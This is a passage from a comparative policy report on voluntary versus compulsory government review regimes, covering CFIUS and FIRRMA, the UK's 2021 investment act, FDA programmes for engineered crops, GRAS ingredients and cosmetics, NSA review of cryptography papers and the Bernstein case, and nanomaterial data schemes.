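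If Kunlun had filed in 2016, the committee might have cleared the purchase, imposed conditions on the handling of data or objected before Kunlun paid. Clearance would have been especially valuable because it would probably have protected Kunlun as officials' idea of a security risk changed. By early 2018 GAO was listing foreign access to personal information among the committee's emerging concerns, separate from traditional ones such as critical infrastructure. Without clearance, Kunlun had to sell by a deadline that bidders could learn from the press.

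Kunlun may not have lost money on the forced sale of Grindr, since it sold the app for several times what it had paid for its first, majority stake. The government's position was weaker than the forced sale suggests, because Kunlun had controlled Grindr for about three years before agreeing to sell, and the sale could not reverse any access to data during that time. Reuters also found, in a report carried by the South China Morning Post, that the approved buyers had financial and personal links to Kunlun.

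### What led Congress to act

Two weaknesses of the voluntary system had become more serious by 2017. The committee never learned of some deals it had the power to review, and it had no power to review others.

Officials had difficulty finding deals that firms had not submitted, partly because they had too few staff. GAO found that the number of deals under review rose by 55 per cent between 2011 and 2016, from 111 to 172, while the number of staff grew by 11 per cent, from 82 to 91. Officials kept up with the submitted deals but had less time to look for others. One agency examined 2,683 potential unfiled transactions in 2016, about 38 per cent more than two years earlier. Most deals had already closed by the time they appeared in public sources, which made it harder to negotiate safeguards.

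The second weakness was that Exon-Florio applied only to deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, although a venture investor with a small holding can see a start-up's technology or sit on its board. *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study for a Pentagon technology unit, found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017, a record level. The figure counts deals with any Chinese participant, so it does not show how often an investor obtained sensitive technology. But many such investments were outside the committee's jurisdiction, even if the parties wanted to report them.

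Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein and Representative Robert Pittenger introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in November 2017. Earlier changes to the review had usually followed a dispute over one transaction, as the 2007 act followed the Dubai ports deal. FIRRMA came from broader worry about Chinese investment in technology. President Trump signed it on 13 August 2018, seven months before the forced sale of Grindr became public, so the Grindr case cannot have triggered it.

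The officials and outside experts whom GAO interviewed were divided on making review compulsory, and many warned that wider coverage would add to a workload that already strained the agencies. The House and Senate bills also differed on what to cover, according to BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Should Boost CFIUS Foreign Investment Reviews, GAO Says* (2018). The House bill would have extended review to minority stakes held by companies from a list of countries of special concern. The Senate bill would have covered any investment in critical technology that was more than passive, and allowed the committee to exempt some countries. The eventual rules are closer to the Senate bill.

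### Which deals became compulsory

FIRRMA extended the committee's jurisdiction to minority investments that give a foreign investor certain rights in businesses dealing with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also covered some purchases of property near military sites. Congress required filing only in certain cases but let the committee require it for other types of transaction. The committee did so within three months, through a pilot programme that began on 10 November 2018. Steptoe's *Treasury Creates CFIUS Pilot Program and Releases Interim Regulations* noted that the pilot's filing requirement went beyond the statutory minimum.

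The Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) applied to American businesses that made or developed critical technologies for use in 27 listed industries, including aircraft, semiconductors and biotechnology research. It defined critical technologies mainly using existing lists, such as those for export control. Foreign investors had to file if they could gain control of such a business, or if a stake of any size gave them access to unpublished technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology. In one of the rule's examples, an investor had to file for a 4 per cent holding because it came with the right to observe board meetings.

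The parties had to file at least 45 days before they expected to complete the deal, and the penalty for not filing could equal the full value of the transaction, as JD Supra reported. The Treasury exempted no country, because investors of concern were routing money through other jurisdictions. It also put the rule into effect before considering public comments, arguing that a delay would give foreign parties time to acquire the technology. Congress had limited any pilot to 570 days, so this one had to end by 5 March 2020.

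Permanent rules replaced the pilot programme on 13 February 2020. They kept compulsory filing for deals involving critical technology and extended it to some deals backed by foreign governments. Under the added requirement, an investor must file if a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of it and it acquires at least 25 per cent of a business in one of FIRRMA's sensitive categories. In October 2020 the Treasury stopped using a list of industries to decide which critical technology deals required filing. It based the requirement instead on whether exporting the company's technology to the investor would require an American licence.

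Enforcement of the filing duty appears modest so far. In 2025 CFIUS formally determined in two cases that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing, and it was investigating other possible failures, including some that the firms themselves had reported.

### What investors gained

The same legislation made filing easier. A full notice is long, and the informal talks before it had no fixed length. FIRRMA introduced the declaration, a form that is generally no more than five pages long and that the committee must answer within 30 days. Since 2020, the parties to any deal within the committee's jurisdiction have been able to use one, whether or not filing is compulsory. If they file a full notice instead and agree that the deal falls within that jurisdiction, the committee must comment on the draft within ten business days.

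The committee can respond to a declaration by clearing the deal, asking for a full notice, opening its own review or saying that it cannot reach a conclusion. In 2019 it cleared 35 of 94 declarations, or 37 per cent. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140, or 66 per cent, which made declarations a better choice for investors with simple cases.

Congress also limited the committee's authority over passive investors in funds, and the 2020 rules exempted certain investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from the new jurisdiction over minority stakes. FIRRMA provided money for more staff, part of it to come from filing fees. Investors did not necessarily negotiate for all of these measures, since short forms and exemptions also save officials' time. Without them, a compulsory system would have added considerably to the workload that GAO described.

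### Filings before and after

The table gives the number of full notices and short declarations for each year, from the committee's annual report for 2025.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | – | 172 |
| 2017 | 237 | – | 237 |
| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 249 |
| 2019 | 231 | 94 | 325 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 313 |
| 2021 | 272 | 164 | 436 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 440 |
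| 2023 | 233 | 109 | 342 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 325 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 347 |

Filings more than doubled between 2011 and 2017, when filing was entirely voluntary. The total was 46 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2017, and all of the increase came from declarations, as the number of full notices fell. Some deals are counted more than once because parties withdraw notices and refile them. In 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them.

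Most declarations are now voluntary. In 2018 and 2019 firms could use declarations only for deals in the pilot, where filing was compulsory. In 2025 the law required 51 of the 140 declarations, up from 36 the year before according to Pillsbury. Those 51 were about 15 per cent of all filings. The compulsory share is probably higher, because a firm that must file may send a full notice instead, and the committee does not count compulsory notices separately.

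Most of the system therefore still depends on the call-in power, although the committee rarely uses it. In 2025 officials identified thousands of potential unfiled transactions, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. In two other cases the parties filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request. A buyer with an ordinary deal is unlikely to be called in, but buyers of sensitive companies face a much higher risk and would lose far more, which probably explains why so many still file voluntarily.

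### The British act of 2021

Britain adopted a similar mixture in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect on 4 January 2022. Its mandatory rules initially covered 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence, defence and energy. Anyone who acquires more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes in a company active in one of these sectors must notify the government and wait for approval. Buyers in other sectors may notify voluntarily, and ministers can call in unreported deals for review.

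The British duty to notify covers domestic buyers as well as foreign ones, but its 25 per cent threshold leaves out small stakes like those the American pilot covered. Its sanctions are harsher. If the parties complete a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is legally void and they risk prison or a fine of up to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater.

For deals outside the compulsory sectors, the call-in power is weaker than the American one because it expires. Ministers must use it within five years of completion, and within six months of learning about the deal. In the earlier example, with a 3 per cent yearly chance of a forced sale, a five-year limit reduces the total chance from 26 per cent over ten years to 14 per cent. The expected loss falls to $2.8 million, still more than the $1 million cost of filing.

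## Food and cosmetics at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run three voluntary programmes under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, with three different results. Developers of genetically engineered crops have consulted the agency since the 1990s, and consultation is still voluntary. Since 1998, food companies have been able to notify the agency of ingredients they consider safe, and in August 2026 it proposed making these notices compulsory. Registration was voluntary for cosmetics companies from the 1970s until Congress made it compulsory in 2022. National habits and administrative culture cannot explain much of the difference, since the same agency ran all three programmes. None of them offered anything like the safe harbour that foreign investors get from CFIUS, so firms needed other reasons to take part.

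### Genetically engineered plants

The FDA set out its approach in a May 1992 policy statement on foods from new plant varieties. Developers were responsible for the safety of their food, whether they had bred the plant conventionally or inserted a gene, and the agency could act against unsafe food already on sale. New food additives need the agency's approval, and a protein that a plant makes because of an inserted gene can count as an additive. The agency presumed that most such proteins would be similar enough to those already in food to need no approval, but it could require a petition for one that was not. It encouraged developers to consult its scientists before selling a new food. In 1994, Calgene's slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato became the first food from a plant with an inserted gene to complete an FDA evaluation.

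A developer usually meets officials while it is still deciding which tests to run. It later submits a summary of its safety and nutritional assessment. The summary covers the source and function of the inserted gene, the new substances in the plant, their potential to poison people or cause allergies, and how the plant's nutrients and natural toxins compare with those of ordinary varieties. Officials ask for more data where the summary seems insufficient, but run no tests of their own.

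When the review ends, the FDA sends the company a letter and publishes it. In the letter, the agency restates the company's own conclusion that the new food does not differ materially from comparable food already on sale, and says it has no further questions at that time. The FDA does not approve the food or declare it safe, and it reminds the company that the company remains legally responsible for the food's safety.

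The agency had completed about 50 consultations by 2002 and more than 150 by the early 2020s. In 2001 it said it believed that the developers of all bioengineered foods then on the American market had consulted it. British ministers gave similar assurances about pesticides, but the FDA's is easier to believe because the agency could learn of most new crops without relying on developers to come forward. The Department of Agriculture oversaw field trials of engineered crops, and the EPA had to register crops that produce their own pesticides.

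Developers had strong commercial reasons to consult. Grain from many farms mixes in the same silos and ships, so a trader that accepts one doubtful variety puts a whole supply at risk. In September 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a maize the EPA had authorized only for animal feed and industrial use, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Japan and the European Union also require their own approval before they allow imports of a new crop. A developer that has already assembled safety data for them gains little by withholding the data from the FDA.

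Export markets cannot fully explain why developers consult the FDA, however. In 2023 the agency completed a consultation on a purple tomato whose developer, Norfolk, went on to sell the seeds to American home gardeners. The FDA's existing authority probably gives even a company like that a reason to consult. The agency could later decide that an inserted gene's product is an unapproved additive, which would make the food illegal to sell, and a company that has consulted is much less likely to face that surprise.

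In January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office, the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling a new bioengineered food. It had announced the plan the previous May, before the StarLink recalls, and biotechnology companies largely accepted it as a way to reassure consumers. The agency expected more developers, some of them foreign and unfamiliar with the custom of consulting it, and genetic changes that might not warrant its 1992 presumption.

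The rule never became final. It would have changed little in practice because developers were already consulting the FDA, and no failure of the voluntary system had put the new administration under pressure to act. A federal court had also upheld the 1992 policy in September 2000, in a case brought by campaigners who wanted compulsory review. The FDA has since extended the voluntary approach to genome-edited plants, whose developers can choose a shorter premarket meeting in some cases. Its 2026 proposal on food ingredients would generally exempt substances that have been through a consultation or a premarket meeting, according to DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026).

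### Ingredients that companies judge safe themselves

When Congress required approval for food additives in 1958, it exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. The exemption covers ingredients with a long history in food, such as vinegar. FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that it also covers new ingredients if the evidence of their safety is as good as approval of an additive would require and is generally available to experts. The statute does not expressly require a company to tell anyone that it is relying on the exemption.

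A company that wanted the agency's view could at first petition for a formal ruling. In 1997 the FDA proposed to replace petitions with a simpler voluntary notice. It filed the first notice in 1998 under a pilot scheme and ran the programme under the proposed rule until it issued the final rule in August 2016.

The agency answers a notice in one of three main ways: it says it has no questions, says the notice gives an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion, or stops evaluating at the company's request. According to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis published with the 2026 proposal, the agency had completed 1,215 evaluations by March 2025. Of these, 961 ended with no questions, 231 at the company's request and 23 with a finding of insufficient basis. As with British medicines in the 1960s, the few formal rejections understate how often the reviewers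 had doubts.

A "no questions" letter helps sell an ingredient to cautious food manufacturers. But anyone may rely on the letter for the same substance and use, so a competitor can gain from a notice it did not pay for. Makers of food packaging can instead use a separate notification that gives the notifier market exclusivity, which is why they rarely send GRAS notices, according to the FDA analysis.

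Consumer and environmental groups sued over the 2016 rule, arguing that the FDA had handed its own responsibilities to the companies. In 2021, a federal court in New York ruled in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* that the agency could lawfully leave notices voluntary. Nobody had yet asked a court whether the agency could make them compulsory.

### How many ingredients the agency never saw

Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have put into food without a notice. A 2011 study, which relied partly on interviews with people in the food industry, estimated 1,000. The FDA economists treated that as a minimum, assumed a range of 1,000 to 3,000 for human and animal food together, and took the midpoint. With 1,309 notices filed, the midpoint gives a participation rate of about 40 per cent, compared with 57 per cent at the bottom of the range and 30 per cent at the top.

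That range leaves out most flavourings. An expert panel run by the flavour manufacturers' association has judged 3,016 substances, and the agency's regulations authorize or prohibit 1,276 of them. The other 1,740 are sold on the basis of the panel's opinion. If these are counted as eligible but not submitted to the agency, the midpoint estimate of participation falls to about 26 per cent. The agency lists most of these flavourings in a public inventory, so it does know what they are.

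The agency cites several ingredients that caused problems after reaching the market. Tara flour, a plant protein, was associated with about 400 reports of illness in 2022. But Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, point out that the FDA found no sign that the company responsible had concluded that tara flour was GRAS. A duty to notify would have revealed the ingredient earlier only if the company had relied on the exemption and then obeyed the rule. In two of the agency's other examples, the herb ashwagandha and the cannabis compound delta-8 THC, officials already knew enough to call the ingredient unsafe. Harrison and Smith, who advise food companies, conclude that the agency lacked enforcement more than information. Their argument is persuasive for these cases, but an ingredient that does slow or subtle harm may never produce a cluster of complaints that officials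 would notice.

### The rule proposed in August 2026

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending the system under which companies approve their own ingredients without notifying the agency. The FDA sent a draft rule to the White House budget office on 1 December 2025. Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* described a strict version, in which the agency would presume that an ingredient was not GRAS if nobody had submitted a required notice for it. Any company selling the ingredient would then be selling an unapproved additive.

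The version the FDA published on 11 August 2026 is much milder. A company would have to notify the agency of its reasons for considering an ingredient GRAS, but it could start selling the ingredient before sending the notice and keep selling it during the evaluation. It would meet its obligation once the agency had filed the notice as complete, whatever officials later thought of the evidence. For ingredients already on sale, a company could send a short form within a year of the rule taking effect. Other companies would have 18 months to comply.

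A company that ignored the rule would not automatically be breaking the law by selling the ingredient. The FDA would consider the missing notice when deciding which ingredients to examine and whether to act against them. The proposed duty, though formally mandatory, would therefore be close to voluntary in practice. The consumer group Consumer Reports objects to this in *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm, 2026), which argues that failure to notify should trigger immediate action.

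The industry lawyers Harrison and Smith similarly expect that companies with good evidence and a reputation to protect will comply, while those with the weakest evidence will stay silent. The agency can give priority to an unreported ingredient only after finding it, and by then it no longer needs the notice. A buyer with a doubtful takeover had the same reason not to file with CFIUS, although it at least risked a forced sale. Harrison and Smith would prefer a basic compulsory register, with a real safe harbour for companies that choose to send a full notice.

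The agency may also lack the staff to read what it receives. It expects about 2,400 short forms for human food alone, and it proposes to lengthen its maximum evaluation from 270 days to 360. Heidi Overton, the nominee for FDA commissioner, told senators in September 2026 that the food programme would need more resources for the task (Zimmerman 2026, *RFK Jr's food policy priorities need more resources to implement*). According to Harrison and Smith, when companies previously had to notify the agency of certain health claims, it could not keep up and ended up just keeping the notices on file.

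Comments on the proposed GRAS rule were due by 9 December 2026. The FDA then extended the deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time, according to *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule* (Beach, 2026). GRAS notices therefore remain voluntary.

### Whether the FDA can require notices

In the 2016 rule, the agency agreed with commenters that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require GRAS notices, but added that a requirement might still be lawful. To justify requiring them, it now relies on its duty to police unapproved additives and its general power to make regulations for the "efficient enforcement" of the statute. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) predicts that opponents will challenge the new rule in court if it becomes final.

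Federal appeals courts accepted binding FDA rules under the agency's general rulemaking power in 1977 and 1981. But those rules filled in standards that Congress had told the agency to enforce, such as good manufacturing practice, whereas the GRAS provision exempts substances from the agency's approval. Congress has also required notices for food packaging and new dietary ingredients, but never for GRAS substances. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what such laws allow instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The proposal may be mild partly because of this legal risk, since a rule that made unreported ingredients illegal would be harder to present as only a way to gather information.

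### The bills in Congress and the states

Several bills would, if enacted, remove the doubt about the FDA's authority. A House subcommittee considered three of them in April 2026 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on Health Hearing on April 29, 2026*, 2026). One was a draft by Representative Kat Cammack, known as the FRESH Act. Under the draft, a substance that needed a notification would not count as GRAS until the notification was in effect (U.S. House of Representatives, *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act*, 2026). This is far stricter than the FDA's proposal, yet parts of the food industry support the bill. AFFI, the frozen-food manufacturers' association, lists compulsory registration among the bill's advantages in *Support the FRESH and Affordable Foods Act of 2026*.

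The attraction of the FRESH Act is a clause that would override state food laws, leaving a single national authority. Dozens of states have proposed or passed laws that ban additives, require warnings or make companies report ingredients they have not notified to the FDA. The FDA's rule would leave these laws in place.

The same clause has made the bill hard to pass. In the column *Publisher's Platform*, food safety lawyer Marler (2026) describes a Harvard Law School study which found that the draft would cancel state rules on subjects from allergens to restaurant inspection, often with no federal rule to replace them. Two of the best-known consumer groups opposed the bill within days, and it was still a draft in September. A Senate bill, S. 3122, would require notices for all GRAS substances, but it lacks the override of state rules that manufacturers most want.

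Pressure from the states eased a little on 20 November, when Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed a bill that would have made companies report their unnotified ingredients to the state. The bill had passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 106 votes to 32. Hochul cited the cost to the state and said that the federal government was starting to do much of the same work (Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026) quotes the veto message). The federal proposal thus helped to stop a binding state law, although it had no legal force itself. The dairy manufacturers' association thanked Hochul for the veto.

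### Cosmetics registration

The statute gave the FDA less power over cosmetics than over food. Cosmetics needed no approval, apart from their colourings, and the agency could neither make manufacturers register nor order a recall. From 1972 it invited companies to register their factories and, separately, to file lists of the ingredients in their products. This review was more limited than the other two, because officials received information but gave no opinion on safety. Companies had little to gain by taking part or to lose by staying out. Over the years, officials estimated that roughly 40 per cent of manufacturers or fewer registered.

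For fifty years, low participation alone did not lead to a law. The agency's lack of power became harder to defend after two episodes in the 2010s. While investigating reports of hair loss among users of WEN hair products, officials learned that the companies behind the brand had received more than 21,000 complaints, which they had not been required to report. In March 2019 the FDA announced that it had found asbestos in make-up sold by Claire's, a chain popular with children, and that the company had refused its request for a recall.

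Congress passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act in December 2022 as part of a spending bill. The Act requires companies to register their factories, list each product with its ingredients, keep evidence that their products are safe and report serious injuries within 15 business days. The FDA can see safety records in some circumstances, order recalls and suspend a factory's registration, which stops the sale of its products. The agency still does not approve cosmetics before sale. It closed the voluntary programme in March 2023 and began to enforce registration and listing in July 2024.

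By early 2025 the new system held about 9,500 active factory registrations and nearly 590,000 product listings, whereas the voluntary programme had held tens of thousands of product filings. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the old programme recorded formulas and the new one records products, but the increase is too large for that difference to explain. Coverage is still incomplete because the Act exempts many businesses with average annual sales below $1 million.

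Large cosmetics companies supported the law through their trade association, the Personal Care Products Council. They already kept safety records and met stricter rules in Europe, so compliance would cost them relatively little, and scandals at other companies were damaging confidence in the whole industry. They also wanted uniform national rules while California and other states were writing their own. The Act overrides state rules on matters such as registration, recalls and safety evidence, but states can still ban ingredients. Makers of handmade soaps and cosmetics had worried about the cost of earlier bills, and the exemption for small businesses addressed much of their concern.

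### Why the outcomes differed

| | Engineered plants | GRAS notices | Cosmetics registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation while voluntary | Nearly complete | About 40 per cent, with a wide margin of error | Roughly 40 per cent or lower |
| Existing authority | Could act against unsafe food and unapproved additives | The same, with a disputed claim that it can also require notices | Could act against harmful products but not require registration or recalls |
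| Trigger event | None involving a crop that had bypassed consultation | Illness from tara flour in 2022, then Kennedy's direction in 2025 | WEN complaints and asbestos in make-up, with new state laws |
| Industry position | Largely accepted the 2001 proposal | Doubts about the FDA's rule, some support for a statute that overrides the states | Large companies in favour |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a mandatory rule proposed | Mandatory since the 2022 Act |

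Participation explains why the plant consultation stayed voluntary, but not why only cosmetics registration has become mandatory, since companies ignored it and GRAS notices at similar rates. The FDA's existing authority offers no simple explanation either. Its powers were weakest over cosmetics, so it had to wait for Congress. It had enough power over food ingredients to propose a rule without Congress, but the proposal carries almost no penalty and may not survive in court.

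The terms offered to industry seem to have mattered more. In both cases manufacturers were willing to accept a federal mandate in exchange for relief from state laws. The cosmetics Act gave them uniform rules on procedure and left the states free to ban ingredients, which consumer groups could tolerate. The FRESH Act would stop states from banning food ingredients, so the groups that have campaigned longest for compulsory notices oppose it, even though it contains the strictest version of them.

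## Cryptography research and nanomaterials: two reviews that ended

Cosmetics registration stayed voluntary for fifty years, although most companies ignored it. Two other American reviews ended much sooner. From 1981 the National Security Agency (NSA) invited researchers in cryptography, the science of codes, to send it their papers before publication, but the knowledge it hoped to contain soon spread too widely for the review to matter. In 2008 the EPA asked companies for data on nanomaterials, which contain extremely small structures, and most sent nothing. It took the agency eight years to make some reporting compulsory, and the rule requires less information than the voluntary programme requested.

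### Why the NSA feared open research

The NSA, which now also has a part in reviewing frontier AI models, deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the American government. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. A recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to read it. Two strangers can therefore communicate privately without first exchanging a secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, devised a practical version the next year. Encryption was too complicated and expensive for everyday use before public-key cryptography and the microprocessor, according to Scientific American's *The Case against Regulating Encryption Technology* (1998).

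*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how open research threatened the NSA's work. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or learn from a paper that their existing ciphers were weak and replace them. Research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some equipment still in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was working on codes meant to last until 2030.

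Secrecy also carried risks, because businesses needed good encryption too. American banks were already moving about $400 billion a day by computer, according to a figure quoted in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984).

### The powers the government already had

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineers' institute, warning that papers at its forthcoming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

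The government also had the formal power, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, to forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. Disclosure carried a possible penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Three engineers in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months. The government could not use secrecy orders against researchers who published without seeking a patent.

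Officials could also influence research through grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA but kept the final decision on grants. Three years later the NSA warned that publishing the results of work proposed by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that the two seek NSA funding instead. The foundation funded both, but required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

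Export controls had the widest reach. The State Department's arms regulations covered cryptographic equipment and related technical data, and officials could treat publication as an export because foreigners would read it. In May 1978 a Justice Department memorandum concluded that requiring scientists to get a licence before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication. The memorandum was not binding, but it made the NSA's strongest existing authority look open to legal challenge. Inman wanted new legislation and also asked for talks with academics.

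### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members were university administrators, mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, and the NSA's general counsel. The agency presented the group with two possible laws, one requiring review before publication and the other punishing harmful publication afterwards. According to Pierce, either law would have made it a crime to publish certain work without the NSA's permission.

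The group rejected mandatory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to co-operate with a voluntary arrangement, and in 1981 they recommended a trial of one. The NSA and the relevant professional societies would agree on the subjects to be covered, and authors would send their manuscripts to the agency and a journal at the same time. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any request for a change, deletion or delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to follow the advice, even after an appeal.

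Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was difficult to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also feared that the voluntary review would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein says both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction, but not whether the authors changed anything.

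Pierce, however, quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers in at most two years would be nearly a quarter of that output, or more. But MIT already routinely sent all its cryptography research to the NSA. If one or two such places supplied many of the 46 papers, most researchers could still have been ignoring the invitation.

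The NSA was also dissatisfied, because authors submitted papers to the agency and the journal at the same time, so outside readers could have a paper before officials had seen it. The agency worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might get past it, and expected the danger to grow as more people entered the field.

### How the practice faded

The review depended on cryptography staying a small field. In 1982 the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and Wallerstein thought this made it unusually suitable for such a review. But annual conferences had begun in California in 1981 and in Europe in 1982, and companies were hiring cryptographers. An American agency could hardly expect authors abroad to send it their drafts.

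Nobody seems to have formally closed the scheme, but the invitation mattered less as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA failed to suppress a paper on fast encryption methods by the Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle, even though his employer co-operated. Xerox had submitted the paper to the agency and agreed to its request not to publish, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. In a New York Times report that August, quoted in MDWiki's *George Davida*, Davida said the agency had "bullied the academic community".

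The voluntary review also did not lead to the compulsory one that Davida had feared. A statute would have faced the constitutional objection in the Justice Department's memorandum, and the scientific establishment also opposed tighter secrecy. A National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

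### Export controls and *Bernstein v. United States*

In the 1990s the government relied mainly on export licences. These worked better against companies than against academics, because a software company needed a licence to sell abroad. Officials readily approved products with short keys, which were easier to break, so many companies deliberately shortened the keys in the products they exported.

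The same rules still applied to technical information. Steele (1995), speaking for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a National Research Council committee that the licensing standards were too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions. Under these rules, the State Department allowed an engineer, Philip Karn, to export the book *Applied Cryptography*, including its printed source code, but not a disk containing the same code. Karn (1997), in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*, told Congress about the resulting lawsuit.

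Daniel Bernstein brought the case that did most to test the controls. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department replied that both were munitions and needed a licence. After Bernstein sued in 1995, the department dropped its claim to control the paper but kept its claim over the code, arguing that code is a working device and not just an explanation of one.

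Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected that theory in April 1996, ruling that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In December she held that the licensing system was a prior restraint without the necessary safeguards, such as a firm deadline for officials and prompt review by a court. The Clinton administration had moved licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but Patel struck down the new rules as well in 1997. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999.

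The appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, so it set no lasting precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let programmers publish encryption source code online without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Patel dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after officials gave assurances that they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

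The lawsuit contributed to the change by making it very risky for the government to use export law in place of the review that the study group had refused to make compulsory. Software companies had also lobbied against the controls for years, and customers could already get strong encryption from foreign suppliers.

### Two appeals for data on nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have structures about 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. At this scale a familiar chemical can become stronger or more reactive, which makes it useful but may also make it more harmful. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected mice with carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, and found that some forms caused reactions like those asbestos causes. The UK Government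 (2009) accepted that nanomaterials could be harmful but knew of no harm from their use.

Britain was the first to ask for data. In September 2006 its environment department, Defra, opened a two-year scheme for companies and researchers to report what they knew about their materials. The minister responsible, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organizations as possible take part, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. After about a year Defra had nine submissions, seven of them from industry. Its scientific advisers recommended clearer guidance on what to submit, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. By the end the total was 11, or 13 by the government's later count. Defra (2009) had received 37 replies to its consultation on the scheme, so most of those who replied either had nothing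 to report or were unwilling to report it.

The EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. American law required companies to notify the agency before making a new chemical, and the agency treated carbon nanotubes as new. But it regarded a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list as the same chemical. A company could therefore start making nanoscale particles of a common metal oxide without telling the agency, and the voluntary programme was meant to help fill that gap.

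The programme had two tiers. In the basic tier, the agency gave companies six months to send existing information on a material's properties, hazards and uses, who might be exposed to it, and how they managed the risks. Companies in the in-depth tier would work with the agency on a testing plan and pay for new data. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

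At the six-month deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported 91 materials. By 8 December 2008, the totals had risen to 29 participants and 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies had joined the in-depth tier, and all four offered carbon nanotubes or another carbon particle. Most submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or what happened to it in the environment. Many companies also claimed confidentiality, which limited what EPA could publish.

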